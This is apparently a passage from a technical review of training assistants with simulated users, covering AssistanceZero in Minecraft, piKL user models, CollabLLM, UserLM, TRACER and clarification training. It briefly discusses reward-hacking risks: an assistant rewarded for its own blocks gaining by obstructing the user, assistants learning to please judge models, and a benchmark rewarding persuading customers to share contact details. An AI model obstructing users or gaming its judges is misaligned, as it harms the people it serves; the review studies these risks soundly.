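Suppose a house needs 100 more blocks. Leaving out discounting, the shared reward is 100 no matter who places them. An assistant rewarded only for its own blocks earns 60 if the user places 40, and 100 if the user places none, so it gains from getting in the user's way even if this slows the work. Laidlaw and colleagues did not report that any of their assistants obstructed the user, but the incentive would matter more for an assistant that was more able to interfere.

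*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) argues that common training methods often encourage language-model assistants to complete tasks on their own, when they should sometimes let the user make an important decision. The share of the house built by the assistant is therefore a poor measure of help by itself. In the table, the fall in the user's actions and the rise in the share of the house completed are better evidence that AssistanceZero was useful.

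### What the search contributed

AssistanceZero did just as well in the test when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off its search and used the policy output directly. Its advantage over PPO therefore came from using search during training. The search found better actions than the current policy would have chosen, and the network was trained to choose them without searching. In the published code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, users without a graphics card can turn off search for faster play by setting the number of simulations to one.

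Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, found a similar benefit in MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns how its environment works. They tested it on eight tasks, including Go, video games and the control of simulated bodies, and scored each version on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0% and the full program gets 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead had a median score of 46.7%. Deep search raised the median to 68.5% when used only to improve the policy's training targets, and to 66.7% when used only to choose actions during training. AssistanceZero uses search for both purposes.

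The Minecraft result doesn't rule out that more search during use would help. The test allowed only 20 simulations before each action, about as many as an older graphics card could run without slowing the game. With so many possible actions, 20 simulations can do little more than check the ones that the policy output already rates as likely. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran this comparison with the user model from training, so the policy output had already been trained on that model's behavior. An unfamiliar user would be a harder test, though Hamrick and colleagues found that planning alone was not enough for MuZero to do well in very different situations.

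### Eight models of a Minecraft player

An assistant that works well with a simulated user will help real people only if the simulation resembles them. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight user models of three kinds. Two of the models had learned to maximize their points, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO model is the approximate Boltzmann user described in the first section.

Another three models learned to imitate players from recordings of five people building 18 houses. The five people worked alone on half of the houses and with an experienced player as their assistant on the rest. One model learned from the solo recordings, one from the assisted recordings, and one from all of them.

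The last three used piKL, which combines imitation with planning. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* to play well in a human style. It runs a tree search with the selection formula given above, but P(a | h) comes from a model that imitates people. The search mostly maximizes reward when c is small and stays closer to the imitated behavior as c grows.

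Jacob and colleagues also define an exact version of this trade-off for the board game Diplomacy. The player maximizes expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the imitated policy τ, which gives:

P(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If τ gives every action the same probability, this is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ. Suppose recorded players in some situation place the next wall block with probability 0.2 and otherwise pause, and placing it is worth 1 point more than pausing. The probability of placing it rises to 0.40 with λ = 1, but only to 0.22 with λ = 10. The tree search used in Minecraft approximates a slightly different formula, but it balances reward and imitation in the same way.

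The table shows each model's error in predicting real players' actions (lower is better) and how much of a house the model built alone in ten minutes.

| User model | Error, player alone | Error, player with assistant | House built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Imitation, recordings alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
| Imitation, recordings with assistant | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
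| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL, recordings alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% |
| piKL, recordings with assistant | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real players | – | – | 80% |

If the errors use natural logarithms, as is usual, an error of 1.89 means the model typically gave the player's next action a probability of about 0.15. Spreading the probability evenly over 20,000 actions would give an error of 9.9. The PPO model's error was higher than that, so it predicted people's actions worse than random guessing would. It must often have given almost no probability to what they did.

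The imitation models predicted individual actions best but built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that small errors accumulate, because an unusual move puts the simulated player in a situation missing from the recordings, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. Planning helps piKL get back to useful work. Its speed depends on c. With c = 10, the piKL model based on all the recordings built 82% of a house in ten minutes but had an error of 2.28 for players building alone. With c = 50, the error fell to 1.91, but the model built only 65% of a house. Laidlaw and colleagues chose c = 30 as a compromise.

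Jacob and colleagues found that adding search improved predictions of human moves in chess and Go. The share of moves predicted correctly rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated around 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for professional Go players. The gains were larger for stronger chess players, which fits the idea that stronger players plan further ahead. People copying a visible blueprint may plan less, which could explain why search made predictions slightly worse in Minecraft.

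The piKL users also planned as though the assistant would do nothing, much like the oblivious users of Fern and colleagues. This may explain why having an assistant present raised the error of the piKL model based on all the recordings by 0.22, compared with 0.10 for the corresponding imitation model.

### Training with one user model and testing with another

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight user models and tested each assistant with all eight, on 100 houses per pair. The assistants trained with piKL users generalized best, increasing the completed share of the house while reducing the number of actions the user took. Those trained with the two reward-maximizing users did worst, perhaps because they had learned to expect too much precision from people.

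Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, reported a similar result in a game based on Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen. Programs trained by playing with copies of themselves did significantly worse when paired with a model of human players than programs designed to play with that model. The pattern was weaker with real people.

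The Minecraft comparison somewhat favors piKL, since three of the eight test users were piKL models and three more were the imitation models they were based on. Good results with these six may not carry over to people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared recorded human games of Overcooked with games played by models trained on those recordings. It found that the models covered only part of what people did, so a test with such models can miss situations that real players create.

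A user model can cover more kinds of people if its settings vary. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) used piKL in the card game Hanabi, drew λ from a range of values to represent players with different levels of skill, and then trained a partner to play well with all of them. Laidlaw and colleagues kept c fixed, but their imitation model's predictions depend on earlier actions, so it could in principle detect that a builder is slow or careless and predict similar behavior from then on.

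### Houses built with real people

For the study with people, Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant that had trained with the piKL user based on all the recordings. They compared it with an assistant that imitated human behavior, which they trained in two stages, as is done for many language-model assistants. In the first stage, a network learned from 10,000 episodes to predict a simulated player's actions without seeing the blueprints. In the second, called supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate the experienced player who had acted as the assistant in the recordings.

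Before the study, they tested both assistants with the piKL user:

| Assistant | House completed | User's placements and removals | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| After the first stage only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded episodes of expert help to imitate, while AssistanceZero trained for millions of turns. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings to make the best use of the recordings, but the comparison is still weak evidence of how well imitation would work with far more examples. They also skipped the stage of training a language model on people's ratings of its responses, because a single step or block is hard to rate by itself.

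The study had 16 participants, each with a different house. Everyone built their house five times, once for practice and once under each of four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the fine-tuned assistant, and with an expert human player. Comparing each person with themselves removes the effect of differences in skill between participants. The order of the conditions varied so that growing familiarity with the house would not favor any one condition. Participants did not know which assistant they had.

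Participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, on a scale starting at 1, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. The 90% confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points on either side. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test).

Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. Laidlaw and colleagues describe one example in which the assistant had built the stone walls one block too high. After the participant broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant helped remove the rest.

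The blueprint made the task easier than many real ones. Participants knew exactly what they wanted, never changed their minds, and had already built the same house at least once. They could communicate with the assistant only by building, so the study couldn't test whether the assistant would ask useful questions. The count of placements and removals also leaves out time spent walking around or checking the assistant's work.

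Participants worked with only one version of AssistanceZero, so the study doesn't show whether the choice of user model made a difference to them. An assistant trained with the simpler imitation model might have helped them just as much. The same question is open for Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal to train chat assistants this way, with a language model acting as the user.

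## Simulated conversations and errors in the simulated user, 2025 and 2026

Chat assistants face the same choices as the earlier assistants. If someone wants help with an essay, a full draft may look more helpful than a question about its readers, but the question may lead to a better essay sooner. Developers commonly train chat assistants on ratings of single replies, which barely reflect benefits that come later. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead trained an assistant on the predicted results of longer conversations. They made the predictions with a *user simulator*, a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation.

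### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

CollabLLM's training program scores a candidate reply in four steps:

1. It adds the reply to the conversation so far.
2. The simulator and the assistant continue for up to w more turns, each consisting of a user message and a reply.
3. The program scores the whole conversation against the user's goal.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 and averages the scores.

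The average is the reply's multiturn-aware reward:

MR(m | h, g) = E[ R(h, m, f | g) ]

Here h is the conversation so far, m is the reply, g is the user's goal and f is a simulated continuation. E is the average over continuations, and Wu and colleagues used three for each reply. The conversation score R has three parts:

R = task score − min(λ · tokens, 1) + engagement score

The task score compares the final result with a reference solution, for example by checking whether code passes its tests. The second part is a penalty for long conversations, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With λ = 0.0005, the value for coding and math, the penalty is 0.5 points for a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 1 point for one of 2,000 or more. For the third part, another language model rates the conversation from 0 to 1 on qualities such as engagement.

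The assistant keeps acting in the simulated future, unlike in a user-only rollout, so a question can get credit for the better reply that follows it. In the folder example, asking would score 4 clicks instead of the 8 it scores in the user-only rollout, if the window is long enough to include the jump and the simulated assistant acts on the answer.

Wu and colleagues give the simulator the goal, such as a finished article, and tell it to be vague at first and make occasional mistakes. The assistant never sees the goal. This resembles POMCP, which draws a goal for each simulation and hides it from the simulated assistant. But each training conversation has only one goal, so the assistant has to learn what works on average from many conversations.

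One of the training methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the assistant to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies. It could go wrong when the user's goal is uncertain, because it uses which reply scored higher but not by how much. In the folder example, jumping to A takes 2 clicks in the 60% of cases where the user wants A and 8 clicks in the rest, while asking always takes 4. Asking takes fewer clicks on average, but jumping is better in most cases, so DPO could teach the assistant to jump. Wu and colleagues' DPO assistants did ask questions, perhaps because the engagement score rewarded them for it.

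All these simulations take place during training. *SocialDreamer* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a program that plans before each action. The program keeps several hypotheses about what the other people in a social situation know and want. It predicts how they would respond to a proposed action under each hypothesis, then revises the action. After seeing the actual response, it updates the probabilities of the hypotheses. On SOTOPIA-Hard, a benchmark of difficult social situations, the program scored 4.49 for achieving its goals, compared with 3.44 without this planning. It needs no training, but it has to make new predictions before every action.

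### What the training achieved

Wu and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. They tested it on three tasks, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. The table compares the original model, the same model instructed to ask questions, and the version of CollabLLM trained with DPO on newly simulated conversations. BLEU measures how closely a document's wording matches that of a target article.

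| Assistant | Article (BLEU) | Code that passes its tests | Correct math answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Instructed to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The average improvement over the second row is 18.5%, but the absolute gains are small. CollabLLM solved 33 of 200 math problems, and the instructed model solved 25. The assistant's interactivity rating rose by 46.3%, though CollabLLM's training had rewarded much the same quality.

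Wu and colleagues also compared windows of w = 0 to 3 on the article task. Longer windows generally led to better articles, shorter conversations and more interaction. The w = 0 version, which used all three parts of the score but simulated no future turns, did worse than the versions that simulated them. The researchers chose w = 2 to balance these gains against the extra computation.

In one example of why the window matters, a user wanted a function to split a text file into tokens. One reply gave code that also removed common words, which the user had not requested, and another asked what the user needed. A language model judging only the immediate reply rated the code more helpful. With w = 2 or 3, the question scored much higher because the simulated conversation led to the right code.

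The training also led the assistant to ask unnecessary clarifying questions. Wu and colleagues gave the assistant trained on coding a set of questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

In a study with 201 people, each participant wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. People were also 15.6% faster with CollabLLM than with the model instructed to ask questions, which often asked questions they found redundant. Everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges, so the study couldn't show whether CollabLLM would have let people finish in fewer. The study also tested assistants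 trained with only one kind of simulator, so it doesn't show how much a more realistic one would have helped.

### How errors build up over a conversation

A small error in the simulated user can grow into a large error in the estimated value. Suppose that in every situation, the simulator's probabilities for the user's next action are within e of the real ones in *total variation*, meaning that the probability it assigns to any set of actions differs from the real probability by at most e. Suppose also that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that everything apart from the user is modeled correctly.

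We can then pair the real user with the simulated one so that they act alike at each step with probability at least 1 − e. The chance that they have diverged within t steps is at most te. Until they diverge, both earn the same rewards, and afterwards the rewards differ by at most 1 per step. The expected reward at step t is therefore off by at most te. Adding this up over H steps gives:

e + 2e + … + He = eH(H + 1) / 2

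With e = 0.02 and H = 20, the estimated value can be off by 0.02 × 210 = 4.2, out of a maximum of 20. Over 10 steps it can be off by 1.1 out of 10, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the possible error. These are worst cases, and many differences between the two users will not affect the reward.

CollabLLM scores the whole conversation once. If that score were between 0 and 1, the error from the simulated user over w turns would be at most ew, or 0.04 for e = 0.02 and w = 2. A short window limits this error but leaves out later benefits.

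In a conversation, e depends on what counts as a user action. If each exact wording counts as a separate action, the total variation is close to 1 and the bound is useless, because two people rarely type exactly the same sentence. A more useful e is defined over groups of messages that would lead to the same replies and scores. It must also apply to the conversations that the new assistant creates, because a simulator that is accurate with an old assistant may predict badly when the new one behaves differently.

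### Why the best score tends to be too high

An assistant chooses the action with the highest score, and that score is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. Suppose ten replies are each worth 0.5, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will be about 0.65 on average, which is 0.15 too high.

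Running more simulations reduces random errors but not errors in the user model. Suppose the simulated user in the folder example always names the right folder when asked, while real people do so only 85% of the time. However many simulations are run, the estimate for asking will be 4 clicks. With real people, asking takes 4.9 clicks on average, so the assistant should have jumped to A, which takes 4.4.

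Training repeats this selection thousands of times, and each round can move the assistant further toward replies that the simulator overvalues. If every estimate in the 20-step example is within 4.2 points of the true value, the simulator could overestimate the chosen policy by 4.2 points and underestimate the best one by 4.2. The chosen policy could then be up to 8.4 points worse than the best one.

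### How simulated users differ from real ones

User simulators are usually chat assistants instructed to play the user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that better assistants can be worse at simulating users. Training has made assistants clear, cooperative and thorough, while real users leave out details and phrase things in confusing ways. The paper's alternative, UserLM, was trained on 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations to predict what users wrote and when they stopped replying.

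In one test, the simulated user asked a quiz question and the assistant replied that it didn't know the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it took on the assistant's role and tried to answer the question itself in 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM. GPT-4o also almost never ended a conversation when a real user had. It did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three of six measures: ending conversations, staying in the user's role and keeping to the user's goal.

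An assistant's score depended heavily on which model simulated the user. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 math and coding tasks, ten times each. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when it also played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM did. UserLM varied its wording and pace more, but it also added requirements that weren't in the task, such as banning certain built-in functions, so the lower score may partly reflect harder tasks. No real people attempted the same tasks, so it's unclear which score is closer to what GPT-4o would have achieved with them.

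*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated outcomes with real ones in customer-service chats. In the real chats, 51.24% of customers eventually gave their contact details. When general-purpose language models played the customers, the figure ranged from 5.8% to 79.7%, depending on the model. The most agreeable model would overstate the assistant's success rate by 28 percentage points.

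This difference also puts a lower limit on e. If chats last at most 15 turns, as the real ones did, an error of 0.28 in the outcome requires an error of at least 0.28 / 15, or about 0.019, in at least one situation. The 0.02 used in the earlier calculation was therefore not pessimistic.

TRACER first learns to predict real customers' messages. It then practices whole conversations and receives rewards for matching the course of a real one. Another language model has scored the customer's interest at each turn of the real conversation, and TRACER produces its own scores as it goes. One of the rewards is:

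R = exp(−α · (D + β · |T′ − T|) / T) · η

T and T′ are the lengths of the real and simulated conversations. D is the total difference between the two series of scores after they are stretched to line up as well as possible. The weights α and β control how quickly the reward falls, and η lowers it for a customer whose interest hardly changes. Suppose the real scores were 1, 2, 3 and the simulated ones were 1, 1, 2, 3. D is then zero because the real customer's first score can match both of the simulated 1s. With α, β and η all set to 1, the extra turn reduces the reward to exp(−1/3), or about 0.72.

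TRACER was better than every simulator it was compared with at predicting which customers would give their details, by 11.4 points on a measure that combines precision and recall. People could barely tell its conversations from real ones. But natural language alone does not make a simulator accurate. Models designed for consistent role-play gave their details only 9.9% to 26.2% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also used TRACER to build a benchmark that scores assistants partly on how many customers they persuade to give their details. An assistant trained on this part of the score would learn to serve the merchant's goal, which the customer may not share.

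### Changing only the simulator

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more realistic simulator produces a better assistant. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model with the same algorithm and scoring rules, changing only the simulated user. Each conversation had up to five user messages. Two other language models, which could see the user's goal, then scored the conversation from 0 to 10.

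All the simulators started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest version received a goal and instructions to play a user. The second began each conversation with a real person's first message. The third also had personas, such as an impatient user or one who makes frequent typos. For the fourth, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on real users' messages in about 269,000 conversations, much as in UserLM.

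The assistants were tested on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the last reply and language models check it against a list of requirements. In a separate study, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side. At every turn, they chose the better reply and continued from it, for at least five turns. A win rate of 50% means no preference between the two assistants.

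| Simulator in training | WildBench requirements met | Win rate against untrained assistant, WildBench | Win rate against untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Role-playing | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing, real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% | – |
| Role-playing, real first message and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

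People in the study had no clear preference between the untrained assistant and the one trained with the simplest role-playing user. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained one, and it also won 57.3% of its comparisons with the role-playing version. Giving the role-playing user real first messages and personas improved results on WildBench, but not to the level reached with the fine-tuned user.

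When the simulated user was a model given a persona, using a stronger model made no significant difference. A newer model with 32 billion parameters led to an assistant that met 59.2% of the requirements, compared with 57.7% for the original. With fine-tuned simulators, increasing the size from 7 to 14 billion parameters also made little difference, but increasing it to 32 billion raised the share from 61.5% to 64.8%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like real users, while a larger fine-tuned model learns their behavior more accurately.

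The study with people used only writing tasks, which may have favored the fine-tuned simulator. On WildBench, its advantage over the simplest role-playing user was 12.9 percentage points for creative writing but was not statistically significant for math or coding. Participants also had to choose between replies before seeing what either would lead to. This may have put assistants that ask questions at a disadvantage, since a draft may look better than a question at that point.

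These results seem to conflict with CollabLLM, whose role-playing simulator produced an assistant that people liked. Suh and colleagues adapted their role-playing instructions and much of their study design from CollabLLM, but their simulator was given only a short summary of the goal, while CollabLLM's was given a finished document. CollabLLM's training score also compared the result with that document and penalized length. Participants in the CollabLLM study rated a single assistant, while those in Suh and colleagues' study chose between two at every turn. Any of these differences could have contributed to the different results, and neither study tested CollabLLM's training score with a fine-tuned simulator.

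### Testing with an unfamiliar simulator

Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user in both training and testing. Suh and colleagues show how this can hide a problem. The table gives the average score out of 100 for each of Suh and colleagues' assistants with different simulated users. The last column is for a second fine-tuned simulator, based on later conversations between people and newer assistants.

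| Simulator in training | Tested with role-playing | Tested with fine-tuned | Tested with second fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Role-playing | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-playing, real first message and personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The three trained assistants score about the same when the simplest role-playing model plays the user. With the second fine-tuned simulator, which none of them trained with, the best assistant scores almost ten points higher than the worst.

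Changing the simulator helped to rank the assistants, but the simulated scores still exaggerated the benefit of training. The assistant in the second row scored 12 points above the untrained one with either fine-tuned simulator, but people had no clear preference between these two assistants. The scores came from the same language models that had judged the assistants during training, so the assistants may have learned to produce responses that those models score highly.

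With the fine-tuned user, scores fell as conversations got longer, and they fell faster for an assistant that had trained with a role-playing user. The gap between the assistants hardly changed as conversations got longer with the role-playing user. An assistant that mishandles one realistic message can end up in a situation even less like its training, so its errors can accumulate as the simulator's do.

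### Training without a simulated future

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant on single replies. The training program took real conversations, stopped each one after a user message, and scored only the assistant's next reply. This method needs no user simulator, but it gives no credit for benefits that appear later.

On WildBench, the single-reply assistant met 61.0% of the requirements, almost the same as the 61.5% for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. The single-reply assistant also beat all three assistants trained with role-playing users, so simulating future turns with an unrealistic user was worse than not simulating them.

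WildBench tests one reply to an existing conversation, so it favors training on single replies. In full conversations with the second fine-tuned simulator, the single-reply assistant scored 80.9, and the assistant trained with the first fine-tuned simulator scored 82.8. Suh and colleagues did not test the single-reply assistant with people.

As a compromise, they propose starting each simulation partway through a real conversation and running it for only a few turns. Errors would have fewer turns in which to build up, but the assistant might not learn to ask questions whose benefits come later. They also suggest collecting new conversations as the assistant changes and retraining the simulator on them, though this brings back some of the expense that simulation was meant to avoid.

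### Simulators that rate the assistant

Training with simulated conversations normally requires one language model to simulate the user and a second to judge the conversations. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, use the simulator for both. Before each message, it writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5 and any complaint. Real users often rephrase a request without mentioning what was wrong with the reply, so it can be hard to tell from their messages alone how satisfied they are.

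The conversations in the training data had no such assessments, so another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, inferred them from what the users wrote. The paper compared the simulators' ratings with people's own ratings of 909 conversations about math tutoring and writing. The correlation was 0.38 to 0.40 for the trained simulators, depending on their size, and 0.24 to 0.34 for role-playing models. Even the trained simulators' ratings are only a rough guide to what people thought.

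Using the simulator's ratings as the reward more than halved the computation needed for training. The resulting assistants did about as well on WildBench as those trained with an external judge:

| Simulator in training | Source of the reward | WildBench requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.8% |
| Role-playing | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Role-playing | Simulator | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned | Separate judge | 40.6% |
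| Fine-tuned, with private assessments | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned, with private assessments | Simulator | 41.4% |

The fine-tuned simulators did better than the role-playing ones, as in the work of Suh and colleagues, but by much less. With a separate judge, ordinary fine-tuning improved on role-playing by only 0.8 percentage points. Suh and colleagues, who trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, found a gap of 5.1 points between a fine-tuned simulator and a role-playing one that began with a real first message. Their simulators had 14 billion parameters instead of 4 billion, which may explain part of the difference. They also used different judges and scored whole conversations, while the later study scored each turn.

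If the same model acts as both the user and the judge, then during training no other model can correct its mistakes about what users want. WildBench may not reveal this risk. The private assessments also cover only what a user could notice, so a confident but wrong answer that would satisfy the user may get a high rating.

### Learning which questions to ask

Role-playing users may work well enough when they have a narrow job. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask about missing details before it generates an image. They define the value of a question as the improvement it makes possible:

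V(a | h) = E[ best expected utility after the answer ] − best expected utility now

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, and E is the average over possible answers. In the folder example, the assistant's best jump without an answer takes 4.4 clicks on average. With an answer it takes 2, so the question is worth 2.4 clicks before subtracting 2 for the user's effort in answering. Pranav M R and colleagues limit the number of questions instead of subtracting this effort, so the assistant has to find the questions that matter most.

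The training starts with a detailed description of a photograph. A program removes between 1 and 15 details and turns the rest into a short request. A language model plays the user. It receives the full description, along with instructions to reveal only what the assistant asks about. The assistant asks questions and then writes its own description for an image generator. Its reward is the share of the removed details that its description contains.

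For each request, the assistant makes 32 attempts, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the average reward. If one attempt recovers 80% of the details and the average is 60%, the program makes the choices in that attempt more likely. A detail that the assistant can easily guess from the request adds about the same amount to every attempt's reward, so guessing it earns little credit.

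When the assistant could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it could not ask anything, the share was 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from asking rather than from better guesses. The trained assistant's questions were also about 22 to 37 words longer on average in these tests and got longer answers, so part of the gain may come from fitting more into each question.

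Pranav M R and colleagues also trained an assistant with impatient users, who could stop answering at any point. The probability that such a user stops after at most b questions, out of a limit of B, is:

P(stop by b) = (b / B)^1.5

With a limit of ten questions, about 35% of users answer no more than five. When tested with impatient users and allowed one question per missing detail, the assistant trained with these users recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the assistant trained with patient users. The opposite result might be expected, since training with impatient users could teach an assistant to ask its most valuable questions first. When the assistants could decide how many questions to ask, both tended to stop too early and so recovered fewer details.

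The assistant trained with patient users also helped real people. In 456 sessions, 76 participants tried to reproduce a photograph by writing a request and answering up to 15 questions. The trained model helped them get significantly closer to the photograph than the untrained model did, with fewer questions and in less time.

Suh and colleagues found no such benefit from their simplest role-playing user, but that user had the harder task of deciding what to request next, how to react to a draft and when to stop. Here, the simulated user mostly looks up answers in a description, and the reward depends on specific details rather than a general impression of quality. Both features limit how much the simulator's errors can affect training. The participants could likewise check the photograph in front of them before answering. Someone with only a vague idea of the image they want may not know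 the answer to a question about the lighting, or may change their mind after seeing a result.
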